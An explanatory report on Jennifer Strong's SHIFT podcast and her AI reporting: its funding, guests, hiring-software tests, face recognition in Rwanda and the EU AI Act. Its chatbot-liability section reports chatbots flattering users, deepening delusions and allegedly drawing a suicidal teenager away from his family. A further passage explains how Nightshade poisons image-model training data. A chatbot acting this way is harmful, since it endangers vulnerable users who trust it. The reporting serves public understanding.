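# Jennifer Strong's SHIFT podcast and her reporting on AI and society since 2023

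## How SHIFT grew out of "In Machines We Trust"

Jennifer Strong is an American audio journalist who has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. From 2020 to 2023 she hosted *In Machines We Trust*, a podcast about AI that she created with the producer Emma Cillekens at the magazine MIT Technology Review. Since September 2023 she has made SHIFT, a weekly podcast on automation and its effects on daily life, which the American public radio company PRX distributes. By 4 November 2026 its feed held 169 episodes. A typical episode is an interview of about eighteen minutes with one guest, often someone who builds or sells the technology under discussion. Strong also watches machines at work in person, and she has used the feed for a radio documentary on superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than people at almost every mental task.

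SHIFT and "In Machines We Trust" have the same host, the same subject and much of the same team, but different budgets, which affects what a listener can learn from an episode. With enough time and staff, a reporter can check a company's claim by talking to a customer and a critic and by testing the product. A short interview has to rely mostly on the guest's own account.

### Radio, the Journal and a show about "the automation of everything"

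Strong told most of her career story in an August 2024 interview, *Jennifer Strong, Executive Editor and Host of SHIFT Podcast*, with Dave Reddy, who hosts a podcast for the public relations agency Big Valley Marketing. She started at twelve, reading yard-sale notices and lost-dog reports on a community station in Tennessee. Over several stints at WAMU, the public station in Washington, she worked as an engineer, host and news editor, and produced a business programme for NPR, the national public radio network. In the mid-2000s she anchored for the Wall Street Journal's radio service. She left the early shift when her first child was born in 2007 and freelanced for years, partly on documentaries.

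She returned to the Journal in 2015 and was soon putting out seven short podcasts a day. She escaped that routine with *The Future of Everything*, which covered AI, quantum computing and other subjects she called "radio death". At the launch she was its only staff member, so she picked the music, mixed the sound and inserted the advertisements herself. She mostly refused to record in studios. She reasoned that although the technologies often did not exist yet, the laboratories did, so she recorded there, or on fishing boats and factory floors. She says the show has been downloaded tens of millions of times. It won the 2019 Webby award for best technology podcast, according to the podcast MetaPod.

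When Strong arrived at MIT Technology Review, it had a newsroom of about twenty and no means of publishing audio. The July 2020 trailer for *In Machines We Trust* described it as a podcast about "the automation of everything". On 12 August the magazine released four episodes at once, all on face recognition. In the first, Strong and her colleagues told the story of Robert Williams, whom police had arrested on a false accusation based on the technology. For the second, they interviewed the chief executive of Clearview AI, which had collected one of the world's largest databases of faces, including Strong's. The third was about police rules in Las Vegas and the fourth was about possible laws.

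Later episodes covered credit scores, pricing algorithms, wildfire detection and software that monitors pupils' writing. For a two-part series on AI in air combat, Strong flew in an experimental plane over the Pacific and fought simulated dogfights. She had doubted that pilots could see artificial enemy aircraft projected against the real sky, because she could hardly read her phone in sunlight. "I can't take your word for it," she said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Bonus Episode*.

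The most ambitious work was probably the 2021 series on hiring software, which Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, reported over four episodes. NYU Journalism's *In Machines We Trust* lists four accompanying print articles by Schellmann and Sheridan Wall. For the first episode, the team interviewed eleven people and put four on air. In the next two episodes, they also tried out the hiring products.

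MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust* won two Front Page Awards for investigative audio and, by MetaPod's count, reached podcast charts in more than seventy countries. Its average rating from 355 listeners was 4.4 stars out of five.

### The summer of 2023

On 8 May 2023, MIT Technology Review (2023) issued a press release about an episode of the "award-winning" podcast, a live interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and promised more episodes from its spring conferences. Nine days later, the show carried its last new reporting, a half-hour investigation of software meant to detect illness from a person's voice. On 14 August, the team released a farewell episode, "That's a wrap!", in which they counted three seasons and nineteen award nominations. In the episode notes, the magazine gave no reason for ending the show.

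Strong ruefully told Reddy that she and her colleagues lost their jobs at about the same time as they received a New York Times review, a second Podcast Academy nomination and a sixth Webby nomination. She blamed no one in particular. The rest of the industry was also in poor shape. NPR had cut a tenth of its staff and stopped several podcasts that March to close a budget gap of more than $30 million (WNYC, *NPR cancels 4 podcasts amid major layoffs*, 2023). In December, Spotify dropped two acclaimed shows during its third round of job cuts that year (Carman, *Spotify cancels 2 high-profile podcasts, adding to a list of cutbacks*, 2023).

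Before *In Machines We Trust* was cancelled, public radio had offered to distribute it. Strong took the deal herself, and the old team devised a new programme to fill it. In the Big Valley Marketing interview, she called the result "mostly scaled down", partly because the advertising market had also collapsed. They made it without pay for the first year.

She also had to start SHIFT without her existing subscribers. People subscribe to a podcast's RSS feed, a file that apps check for new episodes, and MIT kept the feed for "In Machines We Trust." The farewell episode invited listeners to follow the team to SHIFT. The feed then had no new episodes for eleven months, until MIT Technology Review began using it on 24 July 2024 for magazine articles read aloud. It is now called *MIT Technology Review Narrated*. Anyone who subscribed in 2020 and stayed subscribed now gets those readings, with Strong's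 old episodes further down the list.

Strong published a four-minute trailer for SHIFT on 5 September 2023. The first full episode, released on 27 September, was an interview with Gareth Edwards about *The Creator*, his film about a war between people and AI. The next day's episode featured the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on whether an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had changed anything. Marcus had recorded an oral history for the old show five months earlier.

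By August 2024, Strong estimated that SHIFT's audience was "about half the size or so" of the one for *In Machines We Trust*, which pleased her, given that she had no money for marketing. She gave no number. She has spoken of "millions of downloads" for the earlier show, but the period is unclear, so her estimate can't be converted into a figure. Star ratings are a cruder measure and suggest a smaller following. The directory Podnews shows 46 ratings for SHIFT.

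### What "scaled down" means in practice

SHIFT used nearly all of its formats within its first month, though repeats came later. The early episodes included a panel at New York's climate week, a ride in the back of a police car in Rwanda, a conversation with the reporter Karen Hao about a Stanford study of AI companies' openness, and SHIFT's first oral history, which continued a project Strong had begun at MIT in 2021.

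Strong had already used oral histories, conference recordings and repeats on *In Machines We Trust*, and more of them as time went on. Of its last five episodes before the farewell, one was an oral history, two were live recordings, one was a repeat and one was an investigation of voice software. A reviewer on Apple's podcast service had noticed the change, complaining that the show had turned into "people talking back and forth". SHIFT kept the cheaper half of the old programme and mostly dropped the expensive half, so it is less of a break than the change of name suggests.

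The notes that Strong publishes with each episode allow a rough count. Between 4 June 2025 and 1 April 2026 she released 44 episodes. Eight of them were repeats, two were parts of the documentary and one came from another podcast. That leaves 33 new episodes, and 24 of those had a single guest. (A tour of a factory that makes fish-free salmon has run three times, in August 2025, February 2026 and October 2026, so the total of 169 episodes overstates the amount of original work.)

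*SHIFT* differs from *In Machines We Trust* less in episode length than in how much work goes into each minute, which is easiest to see where Strong has returned to a subject. The median episode of *SHIFT* lasted 18 minutes as of May 2026, compared with 22 for the seventeen episodes in the first season of *In Machines We Trust*.

In February 2023, "In Machines We Trust" ran "Aging with robots", a 22-minute episode. Its guests were Dor Skuler, whose company Intuition Robotics makes a companion robot for older people, an official from New York State's Office for the Aging, and Marie Defrancesco. In August 2024, Skuler was the only guest on a SHIFT oral history of the same length. The two shows' hiring episodes differ in a similar way. "Hired by an algorithm", from June 2021, drew on eleven interviews. In January 2026, SHIFT ran an episode with the same title, a conversation with Schellmann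 before an audience in a Manhattan bookshop. That episode also drew on a good deal of reporting, but Schellmann had already done it elsewhere. Listeners hear her conclusions and have to trust her account of the companies' side.

The staff also shrank. Eight people, including two senior editors at the magazine, had credits for reporting, producing, editing or technical work on the first episode of *In Machines We Trust*. SHIFT began with five people from that show. Strong and Anthony Green produced it with some help from Cillekens, and Garret Lang and Jacob Gorski worked on sound and music. By June 2024, Strong's credits listed Green only for the artwork. Strong now produces the show with help from Cillekens, and Meg Marco does the art.

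SHIFT's credits don't list an editor. Someone may well do the job informally, and Strong is an experienced editor herself, but on "In Machines We Trust" someone other than the host had to approve each episode before it went out. Losing that check may be the most serious loss in the move to SHIFT, because company founders describe their own products on the programme.

### Who pays

PRX distributes SHIFT and hosts the audio. Its system can insert advertisements, but Strong may not earn much from them, and her remark about an unpaid first year suggests that she earned nothing at the start. The rest of the money seems to come from several sources, each of which affects her independence differently.

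In September 2023 the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, chose Strong as one of eight AI Accountability Fellows, with ten months of financial support, training and mentoring, according to its *Announcing the 2023 AI Accountability Fellows* (2023). The amount she received is not public, but the same fellowship was worth $20,000 to Schellmann a year earlier, according to NYU Journalism's *Prof. Hilke Schellmann is an inaugural AI Accountability fellow* (2022). Strong's grant paid for the radio documentary, which she described to Reddy as a "deeper dive", closer to what she used to make at MIT.

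Conferences are harder to judge because Strong often works as a moderator, and many SHIFT episodes are recorded on stage at technology events such as Web Summit. In the Big Valley Marketing interview, she said she will not take a fee to host somebody's event and then put those people on the air. "That's not how journalism works," she said. Events she considers journalism can go into the feed.

The rule is sensible and covers the most obvious conflict of interest, but it is less useful for subtler ones. In February 2026 Strong released a conversation with the heads of the chip company Cerebras and the quantum computing company IonQ, taped in Davos alongside the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. At the end of the notes she thanked three event sponsors: House of Collaboration Davos 2026, Futurum Group and J3D.AI. Neither guest's company was among them, and naming the sponsors is better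 than leaving them out, but she didn't explain what they paid for or who chose the guests. The old show had a similar problem, since MIT Technology Review recorded many of its live episodes, including the Hinton interview, at its own conferences.

Strong hosts a second podcast, *The Next Innovation*. Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that helps Irish companies grow and export, sponsors it, and Situation Room Studios, a division of the communications firm Global Situation Room, produces it. The studio's *Award-Winning Host Jennifer Strong Joins “The Next Innovation” Podcast* announced a season "focusing on the groundbreaking Irish companies" in several industries. Independent journalists and academics also appear, and sometimes raise objections. But in March 2026 Strong's guests were an Irish minister and the chief executive of Enterprise Ireland.

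This matters for SHIFT because the two shows overlap slightly. On 14 January 2026 Strong ran an episode of *The Next Innovation* in SHIFT's feed. In the notes she credited the producers and said that she anchors the other show, but she did not mention Enterprise Ireland. The episode, a discussion of the year's technology trends with three journalists, was harmless enough. The two founders of Icarus Robotics, a New York company developing robots for space stations, have also been guests on both shows. They appeared on SHIFT in September 2025 and four months later on *The Next Innovation*, where the producers introduced the company as "Irish co-founded". Strong had covered them on her own show first, which counts in her favour. Nothing suggests that a sponsor has bought a place on SHIFT. But her rule is about events, and she has not said publicly how it applies to a sponsored podcast that she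 hosts and rebroadcasts.

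## What builders and critics of AI say in SHIFT's interviews

Fifteen of the 38 new episodes Strong released in 2025 belong to her oral history project, in which people who contributed to a technology describe it in their own words. At MIT Technology Review, she called the project "I Was There When", and its guests recounted breakthroughs in AI and computing that they had witnessed.

In MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When* (2022), the chess champion Garry Kasparov recalls losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He was used to reading an opponent's body language, but here he faced an engineer playing moves he didn't understand on behalf of a machine. IBM's team kept the computer's practice games secret, so Kasparov couldn't prepare as he normally would. He admits he believed much of the hype and took years to separate his impressions from the truth. He now thinks the important moment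 came in 1996, when he won the first match but lost its opening game.

Only Kasparov could have supplied most of that. But he also says that "study after study" has found more jobs and higher pay in industries with more automation. He doesn't name any of these studies, and Strong, who speaks only at the beginning and end, doesn't ask him to.

### From witnesses to executives

SHIFT's first episode came out on 26 October 2023. Its guest was Naba Banerjee, then Airbnb's head of trust and safety, who oversaw the company's attempt to build what Strong called an "anti-party AI system". The software looks for bookings likely to end in a party, using clues such as the guest's reviews, the length of the stay and the distance from home. Airbnb itself had reported a 35% drop in unauthorised parties where it tried the system in Australia.

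Kasparov was recalling a match he had lost 25 years earlier, but most of the SHIFT oral histories are like Banerjee's, which described something her employer was still running. An account given at the time has the advantage that hindsight hasn't yet tidied it up, and this seems to be what Strong is after. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bonus Episode* (February 2024), she said that people would look back on this period, perhaps within a few years, and be glad to have the recordings. She agreed when her host, Sam Ransbotham, suggested that the moment was probably fleeting.

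She also hoped to put the recordings from both MIT and SHIFT into a museum as "something of a time capsule". In February 2024 she expected this to take a couple of years, but in August she told Big Valley Marketing that it would probably happen that autumn. No museum appears to have announced a deposit since. *Jennifer Strong*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which researches the internet and society, mentions the documentary and the podcast but no museum. For now the record consists of edited episodes in podcast feeds, mostly twelve to twenty-five minutes long, which would give a later historian much less than the full recordings.

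Strong does not send guests her questions in advance. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that doing so is "an ethics violation", because a journalist wants an honest reaction and not a prepared one. Many newsrooms have a similar rule, though it is less universal than she implied. Withholding questions probably helps most with people who rarely give interviews, since a chief executive who has described the same product many times in public can give practiced answers without seeing the questions.

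### Builders on generative AI

SHIFT has featured a wider range of people on generative AI than on any other subject. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of such material. In January 2024 Strong interviewed Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. GitHub's Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. Strong fairly introduced Dohmke as "one of the central figures behind generative coding tools", and he was well placed to explain why GitHub built Copilot and what it hoped for.

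GitHub's chief executive is a less reliable source on how much Copilot helps, and the company had better evidence than his word. In a 2023 experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, some of them GitHub employees, 95 programmers wrote a small web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster. But the task was short and artificial. Impressions from real work can also mislead, even when people have nothing to sell. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, timed sixteen experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software they knew well. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and by early 2026 METR thought they were probably speeding such programmers up. Still, the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is a problem for any record built from interviews.

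A month after Dohmke's episode, Aditya Thadani, a vice-president of technology at the tax preparation company H&R Block, discussed an assistant that answers customers' tax questions. In her notes, Strong asked listeners whether they would trust generative AI with such a question. Thadani could explain why the company thought they should. In March, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested the assistant and found about three in ten of its answers wrong or unhelpful. Strong's old team had tested hiring software in a similar way.

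Strong was less sceptical in July 2025, when she interviewed Kiran Bhat, a senior director of engineering at the gaming platform Roblox. In the notes she promised to explore "how generative AI is revolutionizing game development at Roblox", which assumes that it is, though an outsider would want to find that out. The episode was titled "From Text Prompt to 3D Worlds", but Cube, the model Roblox had released that March, made single objects from a written description, and whole scenes were still an aim. Bhat is well placed to explain why a scene is so much harder to generate than an object such as a chair, but players and independent game makers would be the people to ask whether they are better off.

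### Luddites, poisoned images and musicians

In February 2024 the journalist Brian Merchant came on SHIFT to discuss his Atlantic article on activists who oppose generative AI and call themselves Luddites. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Merchant thinks people get this history wrong when they use the word for anyone afraid of technology. Many Luddites were skilled workers who used machines every day. They objected to factory owners using particular machines to cut wages and make shoddier cloth, and they broke those machines because they had no vote and no legal union. On this view, the question to ask about an image generator is who owns it and whose pay it lowers, and refusing to use it can be a reasonable way to bargain.

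Hollywood's writers had just bargained in roughly this way. The contract that ended their 2023 strike lets them use AI with the studio's consent but bars studios from requiring it.

Kasparov's remark about jobs and pay is the usual objection to Merchant. It is hard to dispute that mechanisation made people richer over two centuries, but the economic historian Robert Allen found that British wages barely grew for several decades around 1800 to 1840, while output per worker rose. So the Luddites could have been right about how mechanisation would affect their own livelihoods, even if they were wrong about its effect on later generations.

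Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, takes a more technical approach to resisting AI. His group's program Nightshade lets artists alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong thing. SHIFT covered the group's work twice in 2024, interviewing VentureBeat journalist Carl Franzen in January and Zhao himself in June.

Suppose an artist wants to protect a picture of a dog. Nightshade takes a second picture, such as one of a cat, and computes the list of numbers an image model uses to represent it. It then makes small changes to the dog picture until the model's numbers for it are close to those for the cat, while limiting how noticeable the changes are to a person. The caption still says "dog". If a developer trains a model on enough of these pictures, the model connects the word "dog" with the features of cats.

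Developers train image generators on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, but Zhao's group noticed that only a small share of those pictures shows any one thing. In their experiments, fewer than a hundred altered images were enough to corrupt a single prompt in the generator Stable Diffusion XL. The damage spread to related words, and attacks on many words at once made the model worse at generating images in general. Zhao and his colleagues wanted to make unlicensed pictures risky enough that developers would pay for licensed ones, not to destroy image generators.

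Nightshade can't affect a model that has already learned from an artist's work, and Zhao's group warned that it would probably stop working eventually. In 2025 Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge and colleagues presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy in their tests and could remove much of the protection. A developer willing to clean the data can therefore get around Nightshade with some effort. Zhao appeared on SHIFT as a critic of AI companies, but he was also describing his own tool. His claims are easier to rely on than Thadani's, mainly because his group published its method and other researchers could attack it.

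Musicians have put more trust in contracts and courts. SHIFT's guest in September 2024 was Harvey Mason Jr., a songwriter and producer who runs the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys. The Academy decided in 2023 that only human creators could win. A song with some AI in it can still qualify if a person made a meaningful contribution, and Mason's job now includes working out what counts as meaningful. Three months before his episode, the big record companies sued Suno and Udio, start-ups that generate songs from written requests, for training on the companies' recordings without permission.

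By October 2026, when Strong released "Who Owns the Future of Music?", a conversation taped at a conference in Amsterdam, some of the opponents had become partners. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license music to it, and Warner made deals with both start-ups a month later. A Munich court also ruled that November that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Strong's guests in Amsterdam were Andrea Czapary Martin, who runs PRS for Music, GEMA's British counterpart, and Ghazi Shami, founder of the record company Empire, who had also been on SHIFT in March 2024. Generative AI affects both businesses, which earn money from music rights, but a session player or an unsigned singer might want something different from a licensing deal, and neither episode included one.

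### Who is liable for a chatbot?

On 10 December 2025 Strong released a 35-minute conversation about chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. Her guests were Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at the New York Times, Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard who specialises in tort law, and Meg Marco, who directs a social media laboratory at the Berkman Klein Center. Marco is also a colleague of Strong's who makes SHIFT's artwork and helped produce her documentary. The recording probably comes from *Friend, Flatterer, or Foe?*, a public Berkman Klein Center event with the same speakers and nearly the same description. According to Harvard Law School's *Friend, Flatterer, or Foe?* (2025), the event took place in a law school courtroom on 23 October.

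Hill had spent much of the year on these cases. The Jordan Harbinger Show, another podcast, links to her articles on a woman in love with ChatGPT, on people whose conversations with it sent them "spiraling", and on a suicidal teenager who confided in it. Metacast's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025) summarises an earlier interview in which she discussed a "mirror" effect. A chatbot adapts to its user, the user takes the agreement as confirmation, and the next message goes a little further.

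The teenager was Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. KQED's *Your AI Chatbot Is Designed to Keep You Talking*, a radio discussion with Hill, covered his months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but that protection is hard to apply to a chatbot, which composes its own replies. The Raines instead treat ChatGPT as a defective product. They say that OpenAI designed it to keep people talking and to agree with them, that the company failed to warn users of the danger, and that ChatGPT discouraged their son from turning to his family. OpenAI replied in November that he had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

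Proving causation is probably the hardest part for families in such cases, since a company can point to troubles that began before the first message. Companies have also argued that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the American constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of another case, in which a mother had sued the company Character.AI over her son's death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict. Since that month, California has required makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and has allowed people to sue if a violation harms them.

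Hill's reporting draws on conversation logs and interviews with families, so it is stronger evidence than an executive's assurance that a product is safe. However, it can't show how common such cases are. OpenAI might have had figures on that, but nobody from the company was on the panel.

### The official who left

Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer, drafted the European Union's AI Act while at the European Commission. In an oral history released in November 2024, he told Strong how he wrote the law and that he quit because he was worried about putting it into practice and about European competitiveness.

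Mazzini has given versions of this account elsewhere. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, written for an investment firm's website, Spence reports that Mazzini thinks the Act goes further than necessary in places. In the second part, Mazzini asks how to regulate such a fast-changing technology without stifling innovation. He also discussed the slow pace of legislation with the browser company Brave. The repetition suggests that he means it, but it also means the account was well practised, however Strong questioned him.

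Brave's host introduced Mazzini as the lead author of the Commission's proposal, which is more precise than "architect of the AI Act". After the Commission published the proposal in April 2021, Parliament and the member states negotiated for more than two years. ChatGPT appeared during that time, and they added rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had lacked. Mazzini knows firsthand what the Commission intended, but he was one of many people who shaped the final text.

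Defenders of the Act say that its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated in 2021 that these uses made up 5 to 15% of AI systems. Defenders also argue that people adopt technology they can trust. Mazzini seems to agree, at least on this point, based on a remark in *Gabriele Mazzini*, a profile on the consulting firm EY's site, that people will adopt technology if they trust it not to harm them.

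The EU adopted the law in May 2024, and Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, expected it to take full effect by mid-2027. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Parliament and the member states have since backed new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. More than a hundred civil society groups and unions objected to the Commission's plans, arguing that they weakened people's rights.

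Mazzini was right to worry about implementation. His fear that competitiveness would suffer is much harder to judge because companies haven't yet had to follow the rules most likely to cost them money.

### Who gets to speak

The notes for 2025 list a guest for every new interview, so the guests can be counted. The tally below excludes the three parts of the documentary and all reruns, whether or not Strong labelled them as repeats. That leaves 38 of the year's 53 episodes, with 49 guests. Each guest is in one group, based on the job title in the notes.

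| Guest speaks as | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, executive or employee of a company | 36 | Kiran Bhat (Roblox), Andrew Feldman (Cerebras) |
| Investor | 2 | Adam Niewinski (OTB Ventures) |
| Researcher or university staff | 5 | Daniela Rus (MIT), Brian Christian (Oxford) |
| Journalist | 3 | Kashmir Hill, Varsha Bansal |
| Founder of a non-profit or campaign | 2 | Julie Scelfo (Mothers Against Media Addiction) |
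| Former official | 1 | Jennifer Ewbank (CIA) |

Companies and investors supplied 38 of the 49 guests (78%), including 11 of the 15 in the oral histories. A few cases are debatable. Bradley Tusk counts as a company head because the notes list him as one, although he came to argue for voting by phone, and Joshua Krzych of the farm co-operative Organic Valley mostly buys technology. Moving both would still leave almost three-quarters. The share was lower at the start, from September to December 2023, when companies and investors supplied 22 of 35 guests by the same method.

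Nine of SHIFT's new episodes in 2025 had more than one guest, but none included both an executive and a journalist, academic or campaigner. The show had brought such guests together in November 2023, when Anthony Green moderated a discussion of internet access in Black communities with people from Google and Comcast, a government official and a Brookings Institution scholar. A count of job titles can't measure how hard Strong pressed her guests, however, and some company guests are candid.

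## Trust in automation: field reporting, product tests and surveys

When Reddy asked in August 2024 whether people should trust AI, Strong replied, "should you trust a hammer?" In the Big Valley Marketing interview, she described AI as a tool that people can use carefully or badly. She also compared it to the car, which people had to drive for a while before they knew they needed seat belts, so she expects some of the harm from AI to come from inexperience rather than bad intentions.

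The history of seat belts is less reassuring, because the American government began requiring them in new cars only in 1968, after Ralph Nader and others had campaigned against the carmakers. But this history helps Strong's main argument that reporters in every field should be asking how well AI works where people already use it.

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Podcasts With Jennifer Strong*, Strong said she trusts that something works when somebody shows her, not because she knows it is technically possible. In 2020, researchers she knew were sure that face recognition would fail on people in masks, but by her account it was working everywhere about ninety days later. She thinks it helped that she had no technical training that would have led her to believe it couldn't be done. She slightly overstates how quickly the technology adapted. That July, the US standards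 agency NIST found that masks pushed the error rates of even the best existing algorithms to 5% or more, although some newer ones did much better by the end of the year.

Strong applied that test when she flew over the Pacific with Red 6, the company that makes the artificial enemy aircraft. She said an air force might want them because training accidents kill many pilots, and because American pilots rarely get to practise against a Chinese jet, so they fly against each other and pretend to face one. A former Top Gun pilot flew the plane, and the flight made Strong throw up. MIT Technology Review released the episode in March 2023, with two guests from Red 6 and two from the US Air Force Test Pilot School.

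A flight is a good test of whether a person can see the images in bright sunlight, but it can't show whether pilots who train with the system crash less often. That would take a comparison of many pilots over several years. Much of Strong's field reporting has the same limit, because seeing a machine work is strong evidence that it can work but provides little information about how often it fails.

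### The English test that accepted German

Strong's clearest example of a failed product comes from her work on hiring with Schellmann. As she told Reddy, they were testing software that scored job applicants' English. Schellmann, who is German, got scores while speaking German, and an assistant in her lab did well in Chinese. Wondering whether the software was translating, they called experts at several universities and finally reached the chief executive. He laughed and said it was checking "vocal confidence", or how confident applicants sounded about their English. He added that his customers were happily hiring people they wouldn't have considered before. Strong wondered whether those people spoke English, since the jobs were in call centres.

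Schellmann and Wall's July 2021 account, *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, differs in some details. They name the product as Curious Thing, which interviews applicants by phone. Schellmann first answered in English and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then answered the same questions by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and scored 6. She repeated the German interview and scored 6 again.

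Schellmann and Wall don't mention a test in Chinese or a chief executive talking about vocal confidence. Han Xu, Curious Thing's co-founder and chief technology officer, told them by email that nobody had tested the system in German before and that the result was "extremely valuable" to the company. The closest match to Strong's story involves a different product, MyInterview. Schellmann read it the same German text, and it rated her a 73% match for an invented office job, which put her in the top half of the test applicants. It transcribed her German as nonsensical English. Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, explained that the software had inferred her personality traits from her voice, not her words.

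MIT Technology Review listed everyone the team interviewed for that episode. The list includes MyInterview's chief executive, but the only people from Curious Thing are Xu and a vice-president. Strong may have merged the two companies' explanations when she told the story three years later, or remembered a call the team never published. The German scores are well documented, but the Chinese scores and the chief executive's laughter depend on her memory.

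Schellmann tried German to test what the companies had told her about applicants with strong accents or speech disabilities, she explained in Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI* (2024). The companies said that if the software couldn't understand someone, the employer would get an error message and could arrange a human interview. An applicant speaking no English at all should surely have triggered that message, but Schellmann got a score. In another video interview, she answered every question with "I love teamwork" and still did fairly well.

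She admits that these tests weren't comprehensive or academic. Testing one applicant can't show how often a product misjudges real candidates, and Curious Thing did rate her English above her German. Still, one clear failure refutes a claim that the software reliably detects when it can't understand someone. Any employer could also have run this inexpensive test before buying.

Strong also observed that the product seemed to reward confidence, although employers had hoped software would stop the most confident man in the room from getting the job. In TED Radio Hour's *How companies use AI to choose who gets hired and fired* (2025), Schellmann said that human interviewers also often mistake confidence for competence, and that going back to purely human hiring would be a bad idea.

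### Hiring tools since 2021

The old team spoke to 19 named people for the episode with the German test, and to students and teachers at a job-training programme in Brooklyn. Seven of them appeared on air, including the heads of MyInterview and the large video-interview company HireVue, and Fred Oswald, a psychologist who told Schellmann and Wall that intonation isn't a valid basis for hiring. The next episode, on recruitment games, included a commissioner from the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

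Strong's January 2026 conversation with Schellmann on SHIFT lacked those other voices, but it benefited from Schellmann's research for her book, *The Algorithm*. Some of that research concerned people who had been harmed by a score, which the 2021 product tests could not cover. On TED Radio Hour, three months before the SHIFT episode, Schellmann described Lizzie, a British make-up artist whose employer made staff reapply for their jobs during the pandemic. A manager told Lizzie she had lost her job because of a low score in an automated video interview. She and two colleagues sued and won a settlement, but she never found out whether a technical fault had caused the score.

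Schellmann also said on TED Radio Hour that almost 90% of employers in a survey knew their AI tool rejected qualified people. She was probably referring to a 2021 study by Harvard Business School and Accenture, in which 88% of employers agreed that their systems screened out qualified, highly skilled candidates who didn't exactly match the job description. Many of those systems used simple filters, such as rejecting anyone with a gap in their work history, so the figure is weak evidence about newer AI.

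Such tools have since spread. Mearian (2025) reported in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* that 21% of American organisations surveyed by TestGorilla used generative AI for at least their first interviews. TestGorilla sells tests to employers, so it has an interest in making automated hiring look normal. According to SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, some sellers hope to automate most of recruitment, while others only want to conduct good interviews.

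The best evidence in favour of the technology concerns its use in job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), an experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, covered about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter and some to an AI voice, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Those the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to start work and stay at least a month. *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring, retention in customer service jobs* presents this as a gain for both sides, but notes that call-centre work is a narrow field.

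Schellmann has wanted this kind of evidence for years. She told Welcome to the Jungle that no company had agreed to let her check whether its predictions came true. But the experiment doesn't show that the products she tested in 2021 work, because in those the software scored the applicants. A machine that interviews well, because it asks everyone the same questions and doesn't get tired, may still judge the answers poorly.

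### Face recognition in Rwanda

Strong told Reddy that she had spent four years reporting that face recognition didn't work on dark skin or on women. The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, but NIST found in 2019 that most of the identification algorithms it tested also made more false matches for African and Asian faces.

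In September 2023, Strong visited Rwanda, where she met women building face recognition systems that "absolutely worked" on the local population. She called it a full-circle moment. By coincidence, Rwanda's members of parliament were among the 1,270 people whose photographs Buolamwini and Gebru had used, partly because so many of the members are women.

Her observation is plausible. NIST found that some algorithms developed in China didn't have the usual problem with East Asian faces, which suggests the choice of training pictures matters a great deal. But Strong gave no error rates for the Rwandan systems, and a visitor to a demonstration is more likely to see the software recognise the people in the room than match a stranger to the wrong name.

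For SHIFT's episode about the police in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, Strong rode in the back of a police car with Paul Ryamugwiza, the chief inspector in charge of traffic and road enforcement systems. The episode first ran on 11 October 2023, according to Metacast's *How Police Are Using AI in Rwanda* (2023), and SHIFT repeated it on 24 July 2024. In the notes, Strong mentioned AI on the city's streets but not face recognition, so the episode is poor evidence about whether face recognition works, though it is more useful for thinking about surveillance.

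Suppose police in a city of 1.7 million people, roughly the size of Kigali, compare every resident with a photograph of one suspect. If the software wrongly matches one person in 10,000, it will flag about 170 innocent people. This is how someone like Robert Williams, whose case opened "In Machines We Trust", gets arrested. National Geographic's *The battle for the soul of artificial intelligence* recounts that, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, his is the first known wrongful arrest from face recognition in the United States. Better software and better rules would both reduce the 170. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition match alone.

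Software that never made a mistake would let the police find any resident who passed a camera, including people on the way to a protest, a clinic or a meeting with a journalist. Fixing the errors therefore makes the privacy problem worse. Whether residents should worry depends on who can search the system, whether a judge has to approve searches, how long the police keep the records, and whether people can safely complain. These questions are serious in Rwanda. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the authorities there may have used the spyware Pegasus against more than 3,500 activists, journalists and politicians, which the government denied.

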